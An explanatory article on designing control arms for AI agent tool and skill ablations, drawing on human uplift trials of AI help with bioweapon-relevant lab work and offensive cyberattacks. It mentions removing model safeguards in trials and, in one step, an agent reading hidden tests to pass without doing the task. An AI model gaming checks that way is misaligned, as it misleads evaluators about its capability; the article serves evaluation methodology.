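# Control Arms for AI Agent Tool Ablations: Lessons from Human Uplift Trials

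## What uplift trials and tool ablations measure

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs commands. Developers keep giving their agents new tools and skills, and before each release someone has to work out how much the new one adds to what the agent could already do. Suppose an agent with a database of known software flaws breaks into a test network. The evaluator needs to know whether the agent would have got in without the database.

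A human uplift trial is a randomized experiment that compares people who have access to an AI model with people who do not. Researchers have run such trials in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and other fields. An ablation removes one component of a system and reruns the test with everything else held fixed. Both methods measure an effect by subtracting the result in one condition from the result in the other, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the comparison condition.

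### Arms, counterfactuals and estimands

A courier firm that wants to know whether a navigation app makes its drivers faster could give the app to half of them and paper maps to the rest. The drivers with the app are the treatment arm, the group that has the thing being tested, and the drivers with maps are the control arm, which lacks it. For a driver who had the app, the counterfactual is what would have happened without it, which here means the time the same driver would have taken on the same round.

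Uplift is the change in performance that access to something causes, compared with a stated alternative. Here the alternative is a paper map. If the firm had given the control drivers printed turn-by-turn directions, the uplift would probably have been smaller, even with the same app. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, states the general rule that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause."

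A careful experimenter therefore fixes the estimand in advance. This is the exact quantity the experiment sets out to estimate, including the comparison it makes. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) say the estimand should specify the population, treatment, comparator and outcome, along with any variables the analysis conditions on. For the couriers, it might be the average change in minutes per round, among this firm's drivers, from receiving the app rather than a paper map. "The app saves twelve minutes" omits the comparator, so nobody can check or use the claim.

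Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. Gipiškis and colleagues found that a paper from the think tank RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, ties it to the harm bad actors might do with AI. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means changes between model versions. Gipiškis and colleagues prefer "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. Their objection is fair, but the word is already in common use. It does little harm as long as everyone allows uplift to be zero, or negative when, for example, an app sends vans down a closed road.

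### Two outcomes, one observation

Statisticians write a driver's time with the app as Y(1) and the same driver's time without it as Y(0). The effect of the app on that driver is

Y(1) − Y(0).

If a driver would finish this morning's round in 95 minutes with the app and 110 with a map, the app's effect on that round is −15 minutes. But the driver does this morning's round only once, so one of the two times is always missing. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

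Sending the driver out again tomorrow with a map does not fully solve the problem, because the traffic will be different and the driver will already know the streets. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a similar example, in which someone with a headache takes an aspirin and the headache goes away. The person before the pill and the person after it are two different experimental units, so we have not seen both outcomes for the same unit, and the headache might have gone away without the pill.

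Randomization gives up on the individual and recovers the average. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0).

We can estimate both averages on the right-hand side without putting any driver in both arms. We estimate the first from the drivers with the app and the second from the drivers with maps. This works only if the drivers in each arm are typical of all the drivers. The firm assigns them by coin toss for this reason, because the result of a toss is unrelated to how fast a driver is or how much the app would help. If the firm lets drivers choose instead, the keen young ones may take the app and the veterans may keep their maps. The subtraction then mixes the effect of the app with the difference between the two groups.

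When doctors choose whom to treat, comparing treated with untreated patients can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment does slight harm on average, an effect of about −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's individual effect, treats only those the treatment will not harm, and the comparison gives +2.17. If the doctor instead flips a coin to decide whom to treat, it gives −0.55, close to the true average.

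Holland noted that when effects vary a lot between units, the average effect may describe a particular unit very poorly.

### Where a tool or skill enters an agent's run

A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. A tool is a function or program the agent can call, such as a database or a shell (a program that carries out typed commands). A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a class of tasks.

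Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, describe a run as a repeating cycle. The model writes some reasoning and issues a tool request, the harness carries out the request and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) supplies a concrete case, in which a user asks the company's model, Claude, to fill in a PDF form:

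1. The harness gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request, and the name and description of every installed skill.
2. One description concerns PDFs. The model uses the shell to read that skill's main file.
3. The main file mentions a second file, about forms, and the model reads that too.
4. The skill comes with a short Python script that lists the fields in a PDF. The model can run the script through the shell and get the list back.
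5. The model fills in the form.

The shell is a tool that the model calls repeatedly. The skill appears as a couple of lines of text in step 1, then as instructions and code in steps 2 to 4. To ablate the skill, an evaluator deletes its folder and repeats the request with the same model, shell and PDF. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against changing anything else. If the prompt, the token budget (the amount of text the model may process) or the scoring also changes, the difference between the results with and without the skill measures the combined effect of an unspecified bundle of changes.

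An evaluator can reset the files and run an agent on the same task with and without a skill, but this doesn't solve Holland's problem, because a model's output varies from run to run even when the starting point is identical. Holland accepted a similar comparison for a light switch, where we believe we have seen the same room lit and unlit because we trust that nothing else changed. One run with the skill and one without give only two random draws, so the evaluator still needs to average over repeated runs.

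### Open-ended toolsets

Anthropic wrote the PDF skill because Claude could already understand PDFs well but had limited means of manipulating them. The control run in the PDF example removes the skill but leaves the shell, so the model can still write its own script to list the form fields or, if the machine has a network connection, install a free PDF library.

An agent with only a calculator and a search box has a closed toolset, so the evaluator can list both tools and remove either. An agent with a shell has an open-ended toolset, because it can write new programs, install packages, or load skills that other people have published. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million such skills, and Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create and edit skills on their own. The configuration file records only the tools the agent starts with, and no complete list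 exists at test time, partly because some of the tools do not exist yet.

The notation Y(0) assumes that "without the tool" means one definite thing. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls this assumption consistency, and gives body mass index as a case where it fails. People can lower their BMI through diet, exercise or surgery, and these may affect life span differently, so "the effect of a lower BMI" has no single value until someone specifies the method. "Without the PDF skill" is vague in the same way. It could mean that the agent has no skill folder but can download anything, or that it has no folder and no way to get a substitute. These are two control arms with different values of Y(0), and the same skill can show a small uplift against the first and a large one against the second.

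### Absolute and marginal capability

Absolute capability is what the agent achieves with the component, the average of Y(1). Marginal capability is what the component adds, the average of Y(1) − Y(0). People often confuse the two, usually by reporting a high score for an agent with a new tool and letting readers attribute the score to the tool.

The quantities can differ widely. Suppose two agents, Heron and Wren, each attempt 100 tasks that involve breaking into a computer, with and without a hacking skill.

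| Agent | Solved without the skill | Solved with the skill | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Wren | 5 | 15 | +10 |

The skill adds ten tasks for both agents, so someone deciding whether to publish it might treat the two results alike. Someone deciding whether to release the agents could not, because Heron is highly capable even without the skill, and withholding it would barely change that. The estimand also has to specify whether the effect is a difference or a ratio, since ten extra tasks triple Wren's successes but raise Heron's by only an eighth. Real systems come close to this pattern. In tests by Li and colleagues, skills raised one agent from 51.5% to 67.3% and another from 18.1% to 34.9%.

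The opposite mistake, assuming that an agent solved a problem because of a tool when we know only that it solved the problem with the tool, is at least as common. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two agents that reason about images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Of the problems each agent solved with its tools, at least one of two tool-free settings also solved 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme. These percentages don't estimate the tools' marginal effect, because they give the tool-free side two chances at each problem and leave out problems that only the tool-free side solved. Still, they are enough to show that the assumption is unsafe.

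Measuring the marginal effect of a tool requires an ablation. Iskandar and Gamez ran one on 25 software-repair tasks. Their full setup let the agent consult system logs, the developers' chat and a ticket tracker. An agent built on GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 tasks with all three sources, 9 with the logs alone and 6 with none of them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 9, 9 and 5. The logs seem to help the agent solve three or four more tasks, while the chat and tickets had no detectable benefit. A gap of three tasks in 25 is weak evidence, although a second pass through the tasks gave consistent accuracies. Every arm also kept the shell and file-editing tools, which the agent needed to do the work, so the result measures the value of logs to an agent that already has those tools.

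Some marginal effects are negative. In one run of Jarmak's code-search evaluation, the plain agent beat the agent with retrieval tools on both score and score per dollar. *AlphaDiana* (2026) hid the tool descriptions from two models on two sets of problems. Average accuracy rose in three of the four combinations of model and problem set under the OpenCode harness, but fell in three of the four under ZeroClaw.

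In one of the OpenCode results, the model Kimi made four attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems. It got 116 of the 120 attempts right without tools and 104 with them. Without tools, it solved 29 problems every time and the last one never, whereas with tools it solved all 30 at least once. The tools therefore lowered the share of attempts that succeeded but raised the number of problems solved at least once by one. An evaluator worried about a dangerous task, where a single success may be enough, would want the second measure and would conclude that the tools helped, whereas average accuracy alone would suggest that they hurt.

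Each of these subtractions requires a control arm to show how the agent performs without the component. The control arm is usually easy to choose when the toolset is closed, but when it is open-ended, the evaluator has to decide what the agent may still write, install or look up. The size of the measured effect depends on that decision. Human uplift trials have the same problem, because people without an AI model still have search engines, textbooks and colleagues. Their designers have had to define carefully what the control arm may use, and they often allow the internet but not AI.

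## Control arms in biosecurity and cyber trials

AI companies and governments use biosecurity and cybersecurity trials to find out whether a model would help someone with little training make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The answer depends on how far that person would have got without the model. Anthropic argues that the comparison should be with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it takes to be the internet.

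The company designed its own trials this way. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Many later trials also use an internet-only control arm, but that label leaves much about the arm unspecified.

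### An internet without AI

Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and models have written some of the pages they list, so a control participant with an ordinary browser gets help from AI without asking for it. One way to avoid this is to define the control arm by date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives the example of "2023 level online resources", a phrase it takes from Anthropic. The control group may use the kind of material people could find online in 2023, before AI was so common on the web.

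Researchers cannot give participants the internet as it was in 2023, so they take today's internet and block chatbots and the AI features of search engines. Participants can still reach whatever people and models have published since. The date is also a loose guide, because ChatGPT was already public in 2023. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this kind of control arm still leaves many choices open, and suggest that researchers may want to block certain search engines and websites for the control group. Two teams could both promise 2023-level resources but block different things, so readers need each team's list of what it blocked to know what AI was compared with.

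### The Active Site laboratory trial

Most early studies in this field were written exercises. RAND and OpenAI each published one in 2024, when studies usually asked participants to plan a procedure or find information. Writing a plausible plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out, so the research group Active Site tested novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results of that trial, then the largest of its kind.

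In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each participant received a goal, free use of a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions on how to reach the goal. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm.

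In the control arm of the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants worked on laptops and phones that the study provided, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every known AI tool, including the summaries in search engines. Control participants could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and videos. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging, because asking a biologist for help would have given them more than internet access. The AI arm had the same web access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter out dangerous requests. The rules forbade participants in both arms from studying the tasks at home, where control participants could have used ChatGPT.

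All 153 participants, including the half later assigned to work without AI, also took a four-hour course in using AI before randomization. If only the AI arm had taken the course, the difference between the arms would have mixed the effect of AI with the effect of the course. McCaslin and colleagues point out that such a course can also teach people about the subject being tested. Hong and colleagues left examples from the study out of their course.

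The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), and without AI, 5 of 76 did (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. The 25 people across both arms who dropped out or missed too many sessions count as failures in these rates. The comparison estimates an intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of having access to AI whether or not people use it, and some people in the AI arm barely used it.

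So few people succeeded in either arm that the trial provided little information about the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish the core tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%. Given the control arm's actual success rate, if AI had doubled the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

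Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The best guess is that AI helped a little, but the intervals include no effect and some harm. A threefold gain looks unlikely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, although it uses far more of the laboratory data.

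The AI arm also made more partial progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps within four of the tasks, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

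That 55.3% is surprisingly high for a control arm. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find the cell task hard, because people traditionally learn such work from a mentor at the bench. But the control participants had YouTube, which participants in both arms rated as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. If the researchers had blocked video sites along with AI, the measured uplift might well have been larger, but it would have applied to novices without access to YouTube, of whom there are few.

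### Wrong advice from the models

People interpreted the Active Site result in two ways. Some took it as confirmation that novices lack the tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, needed to make an experiment work. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. To find out, a team from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio read the AI arm's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026).

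They started with a step that needs no manual skill. In one of the core tasks, participants had to pick the right materials from a supplied set and choose a method for combining them, which anyone can work out at a computer. The original analysis credited people with the right choice if their order included the right materials, but many had also ordered several extras and then used the wrong ones. When the team recoded this step from what people used in their last attempt, the numbers changed a lot.

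| Participants in the AI arm who… | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| started the trial | 77 | 77 |
| requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| also chose a method that would work | – | 29 |
| succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |

Under the original coding, 56 people made the right choice and 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench, which makes the bench work look like the main obstacle. The new coding counts only 29 people as having chosen correctly, so the success rate rises to 12 of 29, or 41%. That rate may overstate the novices' manual skill, because people who chose well may also have been better with their hands, and nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials. Even so, about half of the 60 had already failed before manual skill mattered.

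Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and the participants seem to have noticed. Hong and colleagues surveyed both arms in weeks 2 and 8. Between the two surveys, the AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while the control participants grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The recoded figures cover only the AI arm, so they do not change the estimate of uplift, but they suggest that it could become outdated. Part of the obstacle was the chatbot's bad advice on a computer problem, and a better chatbot could fix that more easily than it could help with the handwork. A newer model could therefore produce more uplift with the same laboratory, similar participants and the same control arm. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models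 performed much worse with poorly written prompts.

### Biology tasks on a computer

AI helped far more when the whole task could be done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control condition allowed the internet but no AI models, so participants used the search engine's "Web" tab, which omits AI summaries. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

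The paper's abstract reports this as "4.16× more accurate", which is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues later give the interval around that number, 2.63 to 6.87, as an interval for an odds ratio, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, whereas a 4.16-fold rise in accuracy would have given about 21%. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about fourfold, while accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The figure to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates, is 3.4.

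That is still a big gap, given that both trials used novices, an internet-only control and several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The main difference is probably the kind of task, but the two teams also recruited different people and enforced the control condition differently.

The one exception among the eight sets was a long virology design problem, on which the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, no real difference. For this problem alone, the researchers had given every participant the published paper that described the underlying method. They suspect that AI had less to contribute because participants could read the paper instead of searching the literature. If so, one document in the control arm was enough to remove the uplift. The evidence is thin, though, because only about 15 people attempted the problem and the instructions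 accidentally left out a required section.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models without a human. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 0.49, while novices using models scored 0.25. Human uplift depends on both the model and the person, and here the novices seem to have lowered the score.

### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, ranging from novices to those with technical skills, and gave half of them access to leading models of 2025. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of linked steps that make up a complete break-in.

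Most effects on completing a chain were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The gap may be because the technical participants already knew much of what a chatbot could tell them, so "without AI" meant something different for them than for novices. The researchers call the evidence for higher uplift among novices limited.

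On the harder chains, almost everybody failed, with or without AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents later solved all of the same challenges in under an hour each. When both arms score close to zero, the difference between them is also close to zero, however much the AI helped with intermediate steps. The core tasks in the Active Site trial had the same problem. A task can also be too easy. If 80% of the control arm succeeds, no AI model can raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

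Scoring each step in a chain partly avoids this problem. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, and helped less with the later work of carrying out the attack.

The timing results need more caution. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although neither result is statistically significant. AI may also have changed who finished, so the finishers in the two arms may not be comparable even though participants were randomized. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI arm's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

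Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The treatment in this trial was therefore a model with its safeguards on, whereas Active Site switched off the safety classifiers. A trial with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary user gets, but it may understate what an attacker would get from a model without them, even if the two trials have identical control arms.

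### Every control arm contains some technology

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials. The choice of control came up as a central problem. Some studies the interviewees described allowed the control group only basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others gave it human experts or alternative software.

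One of them said that a control is "always relative to something", and gave the example of trials of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete and other aids in their code editors before Copilot, so the measured uplift depends on which of these the control group keeps.

A medical trial often has an obvious control, which is the older drug that the new one would replace. People use AI models alongside search engines, videos, forums and specialist software rather than in place of any one of them, so a researcher who takes the AI away still has to decide how much of the rest to leave. Active Site let its control arm read forums but not post questions. This restriction is reasonable for modeling someone working in secret, who would be unlikely to ask strangers for help, but it makes the control arm too weak for modeling an ordinary student, who could ask.

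The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want researchers to state which technology or way of working the AI replaces, and to agree on standard sets of control resources for common settings. Without such agreement, two trials can report different uplifts for the same model, and readers may not know whether the difference comes from the people, the tasks or the control arms.

### When the control group gets hold of AI

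Contamination happens when control participants get the treatment they were meant to go without. This is easier in an AI trial, where participants can get the treatment on a phone, than in a drug trial, where they usually have no way to get the new drug. For this reason, one interviewee expected cheating to matter much more in AI trials.

In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Some simple arithmetic shows how much damage contamination can do. Suppose a share *c* of the control arm uses AI and gains as much from it as the AI arm does. Then

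measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift.

With 4 of 76 control participants admitting that they used AI, *c* is about 0.05, so the trial would miss about a twentieth of the true effect. Others may not have admitted it, but even if four times as many had used AI, the loss would be about a fifth, too little to hide a large effect. If half of a control arm used AI, the trial would miss half of the effect. When AI does help, contamination always pushes the estimate towards zero, so in a safety trial it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

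AI can also reach the control group indirectly, when someone in the AI arm passes on a trick to a friend in the control arm. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover. The risk is highest in classrooms and shared laboratories. Active Site kept its two arms in separate spaces. Laboratories also have a problem unrelated to AI. McCaslin and colleagues describe a participant who contaminates shared equipment and spoils the samples of everyone who uses it next.

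The interviewees suggested several defences, including restricted laptops, staggered schedules and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. Deciding how to pay participants is harder. McCaslin and colleagues suggest bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers are highly motivated, but Paskov and colleagues note that such incentives also give the control group a reason to cheat. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the people who worked on the written questions were on site and earned an hourly wage with no bonus. The researchers could log every AI request on their own platform but not on anyone's phone, and they argue that these participants had little to gain from cheating. However, the control participants may also have tried less hard than someone with a real goal.

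Even internet access without AI can expose participants to material the researchers did not mean to provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data early for one set of questions and asked participants not to look at the answers for another.

### Models that change during the trial

An AI model, unlike a drug, may change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was planning a cybersecurity study, had noticed that the public models could run code and install software. Later the same model, under the same name, began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The interviewee said that researchers who missed such a change during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges".

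The harm from changing the model mid-trial depends on who receives the change. If a new version reaches some participants before others, the people in the AI arm are no longer getting the same treatment. If it reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm still holds, but the result is the average effect of a changing product over those weeks. The second case applies to the Active Site trial, whose AI arm gained GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, partway through the eight weeks. Claude Opus 4 also arrived halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, but only 11% of the participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

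The interviewees' preferred solution is for AI companies to keep a fixed, labelled model version available to researchers throughout a study. This would keep the treatment arm constant, but the control arm can also change as AI spreads into everyday tools.

### Ten people or 153

Large trials are slow and expensive, and some researchers doubt that they are worth it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first try. After a second try, the totals were four and three.

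These numbers are weak evidence. If AI made no difference and every participant had a 60% chance of finishing within two tries, then more than a third of the time the AI group would still have at least one more finisher than the control group. The control arm was also unusual because an expert briefly helped anyone in either group who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the control group's success rate as the true rate for unaided novices.

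They would rather have a detailed description of how people use AI and where they go wrong than a bigger sample. They argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift because people differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success in a laboratory is so hard to measure. They recommend splitting the procedure into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each.

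Their own best finding came from this kind of observation, and a comparison of success rates would not have revealed it. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers concluded that instructions for specific equipment are a weak point in AI help, and perhaps a good place for safeguards.

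Watching someone use AI doesn't reveal how they would have done without it. Only a control group can show that, and when people vary as much as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, that group has to be large. They partly concede this, writing that, all else being equal, a larger study captures more of the important interactions between people and AI.

One of the researchers behind the Active Site trial argues for large trials in a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and proposes running one about every six months. The Active Site result surprised most experts and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Much of the trial's value came from its control arm, which measured what novices can do in a laboratory without AI. Specialists had disagreed widely about this, and now have a baseline for comparing later results.

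The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The post argues that cost is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study well, and that most of the expense is fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to the total. The speed of AI development is a harder problem. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

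This evidence favors large trials, provided the researchers also keep the detailed records that Romero-Severson and colleagues ask for. Even with 153 participants, the Active Site trial yielded little information about its main outcome. The 22 tracked steps were more informative, as were the transcripts and notebooks, which a second team used a year later to find the wrong advice. However, those records cannot show how novices would do with a newer model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that when a reviewer asks for the same study with a different model, the researchers have to recruit new participants.

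## Turning a trial into paired agent runs

An evaluator can repeat a tool ablation with a newer model without recruiting anyone, by changing the model's name in a configuration file and starting the runs again. More importantly, the same agent can attempt the same task in both conditions from the same starting point, provided the evaluator resets everything in between. These attempts are called paired runs, and they differ only in the component being tested. Hong and colleagues had to compare different people, because someone who has spent eight weeks in the laboratory with AI is no longer a novice.

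### Matching the parts

The table sets the Active Site laboratory trial beside a typical ablation.

| | Human uplift trial | Agent tool ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | A set of tasks, with one agent attempting all of them |
| Assignment | A statistician puts each person in one arm at random | Every task goes into both arms |
| Treatment | Access to AI models | Access to one tool or skill |
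| Shared resources | The internet, the laboratory, the materials | The model, the harness, the other tools, the budget |
| Outcome | Staff test the samples people hand in | A program tests the finished work |
| Blinding | Staff don't know who had AI, but participants do | The program gets no label for the arm, but the agent sees its tools |
| Contamination | A control participant uses AI anyway | A control run finds or rebuilds the tool |

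In the first row, the counterpart of a novice is a task rather than the agent, because an ablation tests one agent on many tasks. Its sample size is therefore the number of tasks, and its results apply to that agent doing similar tasks. Active Site tested many people on five tasks, so its results apply to similar novices doing those tasks.

An ablation doesn't need random assignment to make the arms comparable, because both contain the same tasks. Doing the runs in random order is still useful, because it mixes control runs with tool runs. If all the control runs happen on Monday, all the tool runs happen on Thursday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday without announcing it, the evaluator will attribute the update's effect to the tool.

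The trial varies the model and holds internet access fixed, whereas the ablation varies the tool and holds the model fixed. Active Site gave everyone web search, so its trial could not measure what search contributes, although an agent ablation could do so by removing the search tool. Similarly, an ablation cannot measure what the model contributes, because both arms have it, so a small uplift from the tool is no reassurance about the model.

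### Running the comparison

Take the agent with a database of known software flaws. To find out what the database adds, an evaluator would go through these steps:

1. Fix the model version, the harness, the instructions, the budget and the list of tasks before the first run. The budget includes the time, text and number of steps the agent may use.
2. Start a fresh container for every run. A container is a sealed-off software environment with its own files, which the evaluator can create and discard at will. It protects against carry-over, where one run changes the result of a later run through memory, files or the state of the target. If the target is a separate machine, the evaluator has to reset that too, or an agent may find a door that an earlier run left open.
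3. Change only the agent's access to the database.
4. Score every run with the same checker, and keep the checker hidden. An agent that can read the tests may be able to satisfy them without doing the task.
5. Repeat both arms several times on every task, and keep the result of each run.

Step 1 fixes the harness because the same skills can help more in one harness than in another. In *SkillsBench*, Li and colleagues found that skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate by 18.2 percentage points in the Claude Code harness and by 11.1 points in OpenHands.

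Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Jarmak once planned an experiment that gave one arm a modified copy of the code and the other the original. The tasks had the same names in both arms, but the files differed, so the pairs weren't valid. The evaluator also has to remove every copy of the tool. For an ablation in *PithTrain* (2026), which presents a system for training AI models, the researchers deleted the skills from both the current files and the version history, where the agent could have read the old copies.

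Skipping step 5 can produce a spurious effect. In one of Jarmak's comparisons, one configuration led another by 0.054, and much of the lead came from a single task with a difference of 0.300. After three runs per configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task, which one unlucky baseline run had caused, disappeared.

Turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, doesn't make an agent fully predictable, so evaluators still need repeated runs. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 software-repair runs in which scores at temperature zero had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it can change the model's average score. If customers will use the agent at a higher temperature, the evaluator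 should test it there.

### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues applied this kind of procedure to 87 tasks in eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and natural science. They estimate that most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each combination three times per task with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. Every run had a fresh container, and a test program that the agent could not see determined whether the run passed.

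The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with curated skills, which people had selected and reviewed for the task, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every combination improved, but by very different amounts. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 points and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7. The average gain on the cybersecurity tasks was 18.9 points, though there were only seven of them.

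A result like this would be worthless if the skills contained the answers. A skill for analyzing network attacks could include the attacker's address from the test file, and the agent would only have to copy it. The benchmark therefore requires each skill to help with a whole class of problems. A skill may not include file names, constants, expected outputs or exact command sequences from the task. Contributors had to take skills from public sources or earlier expertise rather than write them for the benchmark. The task instructions never tell the agent which skill to use. An AI agent checks each submission for leaks, and then a person reviews it.

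The 16.6-point gain is probably larger than most users would see, because of how the tasks and skills were selected. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the researchers took skills from the top quarter of their own quality scale. They call this "an optimistic scenario". The gain is best read as how much good skills help on tasks that suit them.

Li and colleagues also report a normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the room there was to improve:

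*g* = (pass rate with − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

Heron and Wren, the two invented agents, each gained ten tasks out of 100 from a hacking skill. For Heron, that is half of the 20 tasks it had been failing, so *g* is 50%. For Wren, it is ten of 95, so *g* is 10.5%. The ratio of successes with the skill to successes without it would rank Wren higher. The average normalized gain in *SkillsBench* is 25.5%. The measure can make a tool look more useful than it is when the baseline is already high, since an agent that goes from 96% to 98% has a normalized gain of 50%, so Li and colleagues interpret it alongside the plain difference.

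### Forty tasks, with and without a tool

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 40 tasks, once with a tool and once without, and gets these results:

| | Passes without the tool | Fails without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with the tool | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Fails with the tool | 3 | 10 | 13 |
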